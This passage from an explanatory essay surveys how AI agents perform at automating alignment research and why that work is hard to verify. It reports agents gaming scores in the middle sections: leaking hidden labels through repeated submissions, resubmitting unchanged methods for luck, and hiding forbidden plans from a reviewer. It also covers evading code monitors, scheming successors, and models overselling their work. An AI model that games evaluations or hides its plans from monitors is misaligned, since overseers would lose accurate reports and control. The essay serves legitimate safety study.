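The weak-link argument that Demirer and colleagues made about software releases applies here too, so speeding up one part of a project by 52 times does much less for the whole. If that part takes half of the total time, the project becomes only

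1 / (0.5 + 0.5/52) ≈ 1.96

times as fast. The equal split is only an illustration, but Anthropic's own assessment is of the same order. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company considers its research significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become the constraint inside the company.

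Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment. It took work sessions in which a human researcher had made a mistake, showed Claude each session up to that point, and asked what to do next. Mythos Preview suggested something better than the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 22% for a model from 2024. This is a low bar, since the human's choices were known mistakes, and about a third of Mythos Preview's suggestions were still no better.

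A third measure covers Anthropic's AI research and development as a whole. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

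All of these figures come from companies measuring their own models on their own work, using definitions they chose. The figure for human intervention is somewhat more credible than the others because it makes OpenAI's product look less impressive.

### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that does not produce a numerical score. Most of the team works at universities and public institutes, not AI companies. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers.

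One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, graphics processors for experiments, and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers, and they needed help with only one software bug. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix.

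The research was much worse. The graders gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six statistics of its own design, found that none worked well, and concluded that no signal inside the model would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

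Each agent could also send its drafts to an AI reviewer. In about fifteen rounds the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the human graders later raised many of the same objections. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They did not redesign the experiments, and they left more than half of their budgets for model use unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer that reliably recognized good research could provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Their experiment can't show whether the reviewer they tested does so, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

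Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Anonymous review would have had a different weakness, inconsistency. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Some of the faults were objective, such as both papers exceeding the conference's page limit. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all the failures, but stronger models have appeared since.

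How much these failures matter for the pace of AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. If developers can make most of that progress by optimizing clear targets such as training speed, agents with poor judgment could still speed it up considerably.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

One alignment problem is how people could supervise AI systems more capable than they are. A person who can't tell which of two answers is better will sometimes pick the wrong one, and training on those choices could teach the system the person's mistakes. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by training a stronger model on labels from a weak model that stands in for the person.

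In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described how they had set AI agents to work on this problem. The weak model had half a billion weights and the strong one had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If W is 60% and C is 80%, the gap is 20 points. If S is 64.6%, the strong model has recovered 4.6 of those points, and the PGR is 0.23. If S is 79.4%, the PGR is 0.97. If S is 58%, the PGR is −0.1, because the strong model is less accurate than the weak one.

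This makes the problem outcome-gradable, meaning that success is measured by a numerical score on held-out data. Researchers need the correct labels to calculate the score, but they can hide the labels from whoever is trying to improve it.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. They then started nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an isolated workspace and could propose ideas, train models and submit predictions to a scoring server. The agents shared their findings on a forum. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, they reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

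The agents had advantages in this comparison. They could invent new methods and had the people's code to start from, while the two people only tuned existing methods. If each person worked eight hours a day, the pair spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. But being able to buy that much research for $18,000 is a large part of what automation offers.

Each agent also began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking inside the strong model or reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas. Their score was still almost three times the human result, but well short of 0.97, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Requiring the agents to propose, plan, code and test in a fixed order made them perform worse.

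The successful ideas varied widely. One method, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fitted how the strong model already grouped similar examples. Another, which scored 0.93, used a direction in the strong model's internal signals that seemed to separate better replies from worse ones. The researchers had expected many of the agents' research directions to fail.

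Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. That is plausible when a server can score each idea within hours and discard the bad ones. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents also had reasonable ideas, but they had to decide for themselves when the evidence against an idea was strong enough to drop it, and did so poorly.

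### Results on other data

The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions any number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test data therefore served as validation data, meaning data used to choose between methods. A method chosen this way can score well partly because it suits the particular examples in the test.

They therefore applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems and computer programs were correct. They adjusted the settings but left the methods unchanged. Anthropic reports the results.

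| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second method | Not stated | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method transferred almost completely to mathematics and about half as well to programs, where it still scored twice as high as the human-tuned methods. The second method relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for programs than for mathematics.

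Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was 0.5 points on held-out data, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task, not the winning one. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the result as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's summary also calls the method the agents' most effective.

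That method first asks the untrained strong model which reply it prefers, using several wordings of the question. It then estimates how often the weak model errs and combines both models' judgments into corrected labels for training. This requires the strong model to have clear preferences before training, but on Anthropic's production data those preferences were too faint to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they asked the question badly, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B and did not let the model reason first.

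One failed attempt with a method that wasn't the best is weak evidence that the agents' ideas can't work at full scale. It is stronger evidence that a method that scores well on small models may not be useful on large ones, which matters because experiments are quickest and cheapest on small models.

### Shortcuts to a higher score

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with weak-to-strong supervision. On the mathematics data, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could label answers without the weak model. On the programming data, agents sorted solutions by which language model had probably written them, since some models were right more often. They also wrote tests and ran the solutions to see which were correct.

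Other agents exploited the scoring server. An agent could train many copies of a model from different random starting conditions, keep the one with the luckiest score, and use it to train the next generation. Or it could extract the hidden labels. If the test has 500 questions and the gap between W and C is 20 points, changing one answer from wrong to right raises accuracy by 0.2 points and the PGR by 0.01. An agent that changes one answer and resubmits can therefore learn the correct label from whether the score rises or falls. With 501 submissions, it could learn every label in the test. In practice, agents did this for the five questions where their predictions were least certain.

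Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these shortcuts, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Testing on harder data of the same kind did not help, because the shortcuts for mathematics and programming also worked there. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught using shortcuts, and the researchers used only the chat data for hill-climbing because it offered fewer of them.

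They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without overfitting or cheating. Their own experience supports this. The agents went from 0.23 to 0.97 in five days, but the researchers had to find and close loopholes they had not imagined, and some of their data never became safe to optimize against.

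### Ten measured failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the approach to ten undesirable language-model behaviors that already had public benchmarks. These behaviors included sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong, and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading.

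For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to retrain a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Before training, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper, and a monitoring model had to approve the code. Each method could use about half an hour of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not train the small model on benchmark data or on text from a more capable model.

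The agents optimized three to five benchmarks for each behavior. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before retraining. This resembles the PGR, except that the top of the scale is a perfect score rather than the accuracy a model reaches with correct labels. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of each gap closed. Suppose a method raises three benchmarks from 0.5 to 0.9, from 0.6 to 0.7, and from 0.2 to 0.6. It closes 80%, 25% and 50% of the gaps, and the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 46%. If the second benchmark had not improved, the overall score would have been zero, so an agent can't score well by improving only one benchmark.

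The table shows how much of the gap the agents' best method closed for each behavior, how many ideas experienced researchers submitted, and how long the agents took to beat the best of them.

| Behavior | Gap closed by agents | Human ideas | Hours to beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
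| Obeying disguised harmful requests | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Violating privacy | 57% | None | – |
| Seeking power | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Unsupported claims about a source | 40% | None | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | None | – |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

### The hidden benchmark and the audit

For each behavior, Chen and colleagues held out one more benchmark, in files that only the scoring program could read. For deception, the agents worked on a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and the hidden benchmark gave the model different reasons to deceive. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark tested the model while it used software tools. The hidden test for power seeking was weaker because its games came from the same collection the agents had worked on.

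The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviors. Because nobody had optimized for that benchmark, the gain is good evidence that the model's behavior changed and that the agents had not merely learned the quirks of the visible benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize for only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

For further tests, they then chose whichever of the leading methods did best on the hidden benchmark. Because they had used that benchmark to choose, they needed a different test and used Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents situations and talks to the model being tested, and a judge scores its worst behavior. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every behavior and length of conversation. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Claude Sonnet 4.6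 was both auditor and judge, so the audit could share blind spots with the Claude agents that designed the methods.

The improvements came with lower scores for following exact instructions. These scores fell for all ten behaviors, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten. A method failed the capability check only if the retrained model was clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following exact instructions. Chen and colleagues explain in their appendix that, with 200 to 300 questions per test, a score could drop by roughly 11 to 13 points before a method failed the check.

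### The contest with 28 researchers

The human ideas came from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had written a paper on at least one of the behaviors. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the ten behaviors. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it as they had scored the agents' methods. The agents' best method scored higher than the human ideas on all seven behaviors, after an average of 6.4 hours.

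Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted their ideas once and could not revise them. This was a serious handicap, since an idea scored zero if it improved only three of the four benchmarks or damaged the model's general abilities slightly too much. An agent that scored zero could see the result and try again, as people do in ordinary research. On power seeking, reward hacking and social bias, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, so the agents needed only one working method to win.

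The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and random error gave each score a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score would be about 11 points too high on average. That could account for much of the agents' lead on sycophancy, where they closed 26% of the gap and the best human idea closed 12%, but not for their lead on disguised harmful requests, where the figures were 67% and 10%.

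A further experiment shows more clearly how much the human ideas helped. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs, each from a different human idea, and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. In a separate test on disguised harmful requests, giving each of five agents a different human idea made their methods more varied at first, but the variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

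This suggests that the agents did not need the researchers' starting points for these problems, but it doesn't show that the agents' ideas were more original. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method used the same basic approach, training a model to give its own honest answer whether or not someone is pressing it to say something else. The agents had also read a survey of the published literature, and for most behaviors they converged on its dominant method.

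### Cheating under closer watch

The August study closed some of the loopholes in the April one. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could no longer discover labels by changing one answer at a time. A monitoring model also checked their code before it ran.

After each run, another monitor searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. In ten cases an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three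 on its leaderboard.

The true rate could be higher, because the monitor counts only the cheating it detects. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder could leave its real plan out of its written reasoning.

### Where the score comes from

In the August study's last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and could do so only by creating training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4, but the agent had optimized the Petri audit directly, so Petri could not serve as an independent test as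 it had for the small models.

Both studies came from Anthropic's research program and used its models as agents. The researchers have published their code, so outsiders can repeat the experiments on open models but not those on Claude.

The evidence is fairly strong that agents can already do useful alignment research when the problem has a score. They improved every measured behavior, and most gains held up on a test the agents had not seen. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour while the researchers earned $150, so a laboratory can afford many failed ideas. Verifiability therefore does not in itself favor capability research over alignment research. Agents can hill-climb on a deception benchmark just as they can on the running time of training code.

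Being able to score a method quickly matters as much as being able to score it at all. With half an hour of training per method, five agents could test about 150 ideas in two days. If a behavior appeared only in work lasting two days, the same agents would get one attempt each. Chen and colleagues expect alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Their methods also address only behaviors that someone has already noticed and measured, and other alignment work has no usable score.

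People also did most of the work of making these scores trustworthy. Human researchers chose the benchmarks, read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate, and decided what to hide from the agents. This requires judging what evidence would settle a question, the skill at which the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues were weakest. Until agents improve at it, the number of alignment problems they can work on will depend on how quickly people can build good tests.

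## Alignment work whose results cannot be checked safely

For some alignment problems, nobody yet knows how to build a good test. Researchers can measure how often a chatbot gives in to a user who is wrong, but they can't measure in advance whether a system much more capable than its makers would stay honest once it could deceive them and get away with it. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI think this makes it risky to hand alignment research to AI agents. They worry that even agents that don't intend to deceive anyone could produce a convincing but wrong case that a dangerous system is safe.

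### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024 Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues, proposed a scale of research tasks from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether an attempt meets them. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

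A fuzzy task can be easy to judge. It is hard to write rules for what makes a picture show a bus, but people can easily tell whether it does, so they can supply reliable training labels. Bowkis and colleagues put ordinary writing in the same group. They reserve the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" for tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

Systematic error is worse than disagreement. If 101 judges each have an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the majority is almost always right, but if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they are no better than one judge. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, though they had little evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory. They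 could correct this mistake because hypotheses in physics are fairly easy to test. Bowkis and colleagues note that psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, correct their mistakes less reliably.

### What the agents would have to deliver

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan for aligning successive generations of AI agents. Agent N and human researchers study how to align a more capable successor, Agent N+1. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which helps to assess Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the work with each generation.

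If each assessment in such a chain has a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming successor, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. After the first mistake, a scheming agent would help write the next assessment.

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent is not scheming, so their argument does not depend on sabotage. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because people would then at least know they had failed.

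One argument starts from the premise that nobody can directly measure whether a system is aligned, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers instead use proxies, such as questions that test honesty, probes that read a model's internal signals, and model organisms, which are small models deliberately trained to misbehave.

Someone then has to judge how much a proxy reveals about the real system. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the models that researchers have trained to hide a goal. If it works equally well on a model that developed a hidden goal by itself, it misses 5% of them. If there is only an even chance that it works on such models at all, the expected miss rate is

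0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 100% = 52.5%

Improving the detector from 95% to 99% would lower this figure only to 50.5%. The judgment about relevance matters far more than the measured score, and more experiments on the trained models would not settle it. Capabilities research has less of this problem because researchers can usually measure its target, such as a benchmark score.

Tasks that look well defined can also require judgment. An agent that searches for bad behavior in a model must decide which behaviors to look for, how to set up the test situations, and how to interpret ambiguous replies. Those choices affect what the final count of failures means.

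### Ten tests with one blind spot

An assessment would combine many pieces of evidence, and combining them correctly requires knowing how much they depend on one another. Suppose researchers have ten tests for scheming, and each misses 10% of scheming models. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten tests miss a given scheming model is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that 5% of scheming models have some feature that none of the tests can detect. Each test misses 5.3% of the other scheming models, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. But the chance that all ten tests miss a given scheming model is about 5%.

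The table shows how this affects the conclusion if the researchers initially put the chance of scheming at 20%, the tests never flag a model that isn't scheming, and the model passes all of them.

| Evidence | Chance that every test misses a schemer | Chance of scheming after the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 10% | 2.4% |
| Ten tests, 5% shared blind spot | 5% | 1.2% |
| Ten tests, 1% shared blind spot | 1% | 0.25% |
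| Ten independent tests | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 40 billion |

With the 5% blind spot, running nine more tests after the first only halves the remaining risk. A researcher who assumed the tests were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 500 million, even though every test was exactly as accurate as claimed.

Running all ten tests on a few hundred models known to be scheming would reveal even the 1% blind spot, because all ten tests would miss about one model in every hundred. But researchers would have to create those models themselves, and the blind spot might come from whatever makes real schemers different from artificial ones.

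In a real assessment, the blind spot could be a mistaken theory of how AI agents come to behave as they do, if all the studies assumed it. Bowkis and colleagues expect such links between errors to be more common when agents do the research, because copies of one model share weights, training data and habits, though human reviewers share biases too. Links can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to steer its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

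Bowkis and colleagues think it could help to map which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, as safety engineers sometimes do, but such a map can include only the dependencies that someone has noticed. They also suggest having an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. The score would be easy to compute, and people would have fewer papers to check. But if the original papers shared a mistake, the condensed studies would score well for leading the second agent to the same mistaken conclusions.

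### Errors that survive review

Training on human approval could also change which errors remain. Suppose a model's research contains 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 95% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 78 errors and miss 22.

Training then penalizes the errors that reviewers catch. If it removes nine tenths of the plain errors and none of the subtle ones, 28 errors remain. Reviewers find about 10 of them and miss 18. The work looks much cleaner, but reviewers now miss 66% of its errors, up from 22%.

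In this example the number of undetected errors falls slightly, so concentration alone doesn't make the research worse, but it does make a clean review less reassuring. The research gets worse only if training also makes subtle errors more common, which could happen if they win approval. For example, a reviewer may prefer a confident conclusion to a correct one full of qualifications. Bowkis and colleagues think optimization could make errors progressively harder to spot in this way.

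They also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would make and reviewers therefore don't look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested. Agents could also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and eventually arguments that people can't follow. If agents begin to invent measures of alignment as well as optimize them, a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that used it.

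There is some evidence that current models make their work look better than it is. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes AI systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. He bases this on his experience of using them, not on a measured rate. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their prediction that agents' errors will become harder to find than people's is plausible, but nobody has tested it on alignment research.

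### Direct feedback and safe feedback

Undetected errors matter less when researchers can try something, see it fail and try again. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at AISI, explains why alignment may not work this way. Feedback is direct when it comes from the outcome people care about, and safe when a bad outcome does little damage. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die if it fails. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may respond differently from a person.

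Most fields have some feedback between these extremes. The table extends the comparison to AI.

| Goal | Safe but indirect | In between | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| An effective drug | Cells in a dish | Small trials on volunteers | Treating every patient |
| An AI system that makes money | Benchmark scores | A trial with a few customers | The company's profits |
| An aligned system that exceeds human ability | Honesty tests, experiments on weaker models | Limited use under close monitoring | Giving the system real power |

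For an AI system meant to make money, even the direct test is tolerable. If the product fails, the company loses revenue or faces a lawsuit, and it can change the product. Results also provide feedback on the fuzzy tasks that contribute to them, though this feedback can be slow and sparse. A document about company culture is hard to score, but it may eventually affect profits. A capabilities researcher's new idea may be hard to judge, but if it is good it should eventually raise benchmark scores. Griffin claims only that collecting this feedback is not the dangerous part of capabilities research, which may still produce a dangerous system.

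For the most capable systems, the direct test of alignment is to deploy one and see whether it causes a catastrophe. If it does, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. The safe alternatives are also weaker than in medicine, because a capable model may recognize a test and behave differently in it, while a molecule acts the same way in or out of a trial.

Griffin's argument applies less to present systems. The Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI direct evidence that its sandbox had failed, and people could repair the damage. Developers will probably learn a good deal about alignment from failures like this one. But a scheming system would have reason to behave well until it could succeed, so small failures might give no warning of the most serious one.

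How much this asymmetry matters depends on whether alignment research can solve the problems of each level of capability before systems reach that level. It doesn't otherwise need to advance as fast as capabilities research. In Griffin's view, whether automated research can solve these problems in time depends largely on whether anyone finds alignment tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback.

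### Leike on judging and producing research

Three years before Bowkis and colleagues published their argument, Leike (2023) gave a reason for optimism in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers. He argued that in most fields, checking something takes less work than producing it, an asymmetry Wei later described. There are exceptions, such as deciding whether a signature is genuine, but he thinks alignment research follows the general rule.

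He proposed giving people AI assistants to make evaluation even easier. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but if an assistant names the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug, a programmer can quickly confirm it. People would first train the assistant on tasks they can judge alone. With its help, they could judge harder tasks and use those to train a better assistant, and so on.

Leike also described a way to measure whether such help works. Researchers take a real answer, plant a subtle flaw in a copy, and show an evaluator one of the two at random. They give only some evaluators an assistant and compare how often each group finds the flaw. In an earlier experiment on summaries, people found more flaws when they could read critiques written by a language model. Some of the summaries had planted flaws, but Leike acknowledged that these may have been easy to find.

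Assistants would help with many of the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Any reviewer can see the problem once someone points out that a file name reveals the purpose of a test. An assistant could even point out that ten papers share an assumption, but the reviewer would still have to decide how much to lower the estimate of safety, which no single faulty line would settle.

A person can check a flaw that an AI assistant reports, but when the assistant reports none, it is harder to tell whether the research is sound or the assistant missed something. Leike conceded that an AI system would have an incentive to make proposals that look good but contain flaws people can't easily find. He also said he didn't know how to tell when people could trust an assistant on tasks they can't judge themselves.

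Leike argued that it would be very strange if good alignment research were as hard to recognize as to produce, because researchers then couldn't convince one another of good ideas and everyone would have to discover each idea separately. This is a fair argument that people can recognize some good research, but it doesn't show that they reliably reject bad research. Physicists, for example, convinced one another that the aether existed. Leike has since said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because present models aren't really superhuman.

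### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) separates alignment research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, such as that of Wen and colleagues' agents, people check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they judge whether an experiment was sound and whether its interpretation fits the data and predicts new results. In "conceptual research", neither experiments nor formal proof can settle the question by the time people need an answer, so they can only think and argue about it. Identifying new ways AI systems might become dangerous and planning an overall safety strategy are often conceptual.

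The categories depend on the evidence available, not the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity required a great conceptual leap, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because mathematics and experiments could test it. A question can also change category, as when models become capable enough for researchers to test an old theory about deception.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, because people have a good record of judging experimental science and alignment researchers have unusually good conditions for experiments. They can examine every weight in a model, repeat an experiment at computer speed, and often use less computing power than capabilities researchers need. He is more worried about conceptual research. Philosophers and forecasters disagree persistently, and he thinks people have a weak record of judging conceptual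 work.

He therefore proposes using automated experimental research to improve the methods for judging conceptual research. For example, a developer could leave recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists who are not string theorists would then try to reach those results using the model and various kinds of help. Because the researchers know the answers, they can measure which kinds of help work. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, or ask for forecasts of events after the model's training data ended.

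This answers part of the objection, because it makes the quality of a checking method measurable even when the quality of a particular conceptual argument is not. Agents could then improve those methods by trial and error. Carlsmith also aims for agents that match the best human alignment researchers, rather than the higher target of superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person). Those agents could work on the harder problems much faster than people can. People should still be able to follow most arguments from agents at that level.

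Under the proposal, a method that works on questions with known answers may still fail on questions without them. One that helps physicists reproduce a published result may not help anyone judge a safety case that no expert has got right. A scheming model could also do honest work only when it suspected that researchers knew the answer. Carlsmith accepts that even the safety case for these human-level agents would be partly conceptual. Someone would have to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, and the example of the ten tests shows how badly that can go wrong.

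He is somewhat reassured that other industries also need AI systems that can judge open-ended work, so companies will try hard to solve the same problems. But the solutions may come too late, because a laboratory might use AI to improve AI long before it automates fields such as biology, and the resulting capable systems might already be scheming. Mistakes in capabilities research are also easier to recover from than mistakes in alignment research, because the laboratory can try again after a training run fails.

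### Hoping that skill carries over

If training on easier tasks also made models good at hard ones, developers might not need to judge the hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discusses this possibility. They doubt that models' current skills on fuzzy tasks are good evidence for it. A model may write well because it trained on people's reactions to writing, not because its skill at mathematics carried over. An experiment by Yin and colleagues supports this doubt somewhat, since practice with answer keys improved conversation much less than training on chat did.

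A developer could instead train an agent on a task that closely resembles the real one. For example, to build an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, the developer could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which have answer keys. The agent might learn a lot about why models lie. But if those tests classify well-rehearsed lies as honest, it could predict every result and still make the same mistake. The developer would find out only by evaluating the agent's experiments, which people can't do reliably.

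Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying this problem on tasks where the correct answer can be known. Some tasks are hard for an amateur to judge but easy for an expert, so researchers could train a model under amateur supervision and have experts check whether the skill carried over. They could also use research completed after a model's training data ended. Both designs would show whether a method works across the gap between amateurs and experts. Supervising a system more capable than any expert would still require assuming that the method works across a wider gap.

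### Whether models recognize good research proposals

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (March 2026) predicted that AI would almost fully automate clearly specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He did not expect AI to reach that level within 18 months at turning vague worries into precise questions. For example, a model is deceptively aligned if it only pretends to share its developers' goals, and researchers would have to define this precisely enough that a test would measure the right thing. He wrote that three of the five research agendas he was considering had not found the right precise questions. He expected AI to help by suggesting many possible definitions, but thought people would still have to choose among them. He called the quantitative evidence on this kind of work thin.

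In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton have since measured the related skill of judging proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to questions based on real projects. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four reading each set. Pairs then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

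Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only for revised judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these judgments 77% of the time.

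The low initial agreement supports the claim that such work has no dependable answer key. But it may exaggerate how hard the proposals are to judge, because one model wrote them all and many may have been about equally good. The 77% figure overstates agreement, since Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest cases.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, matching the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. The others scored no better than chance. Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if 19 models had preferences unrelated to the researchers', the best of them would match about 60% of 92 pairs by luck. Fable 5 also improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% to 60% when it compared two proposals and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time. This is somewhat more convincing, but both tests used the same pairs, so they don't independently confirm each other.

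Some of the models' errors look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave its choice by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, contrary to the rubric in their instructions. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

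A model that matched experienced researchers on such a benchmark could save them a lot of time by discarding weak proposals, but its choices could still be wrong. The benchmark rewards agreement with the researchers, so a model could reach 77% by learning the mistakes they share as well as their good judgment.

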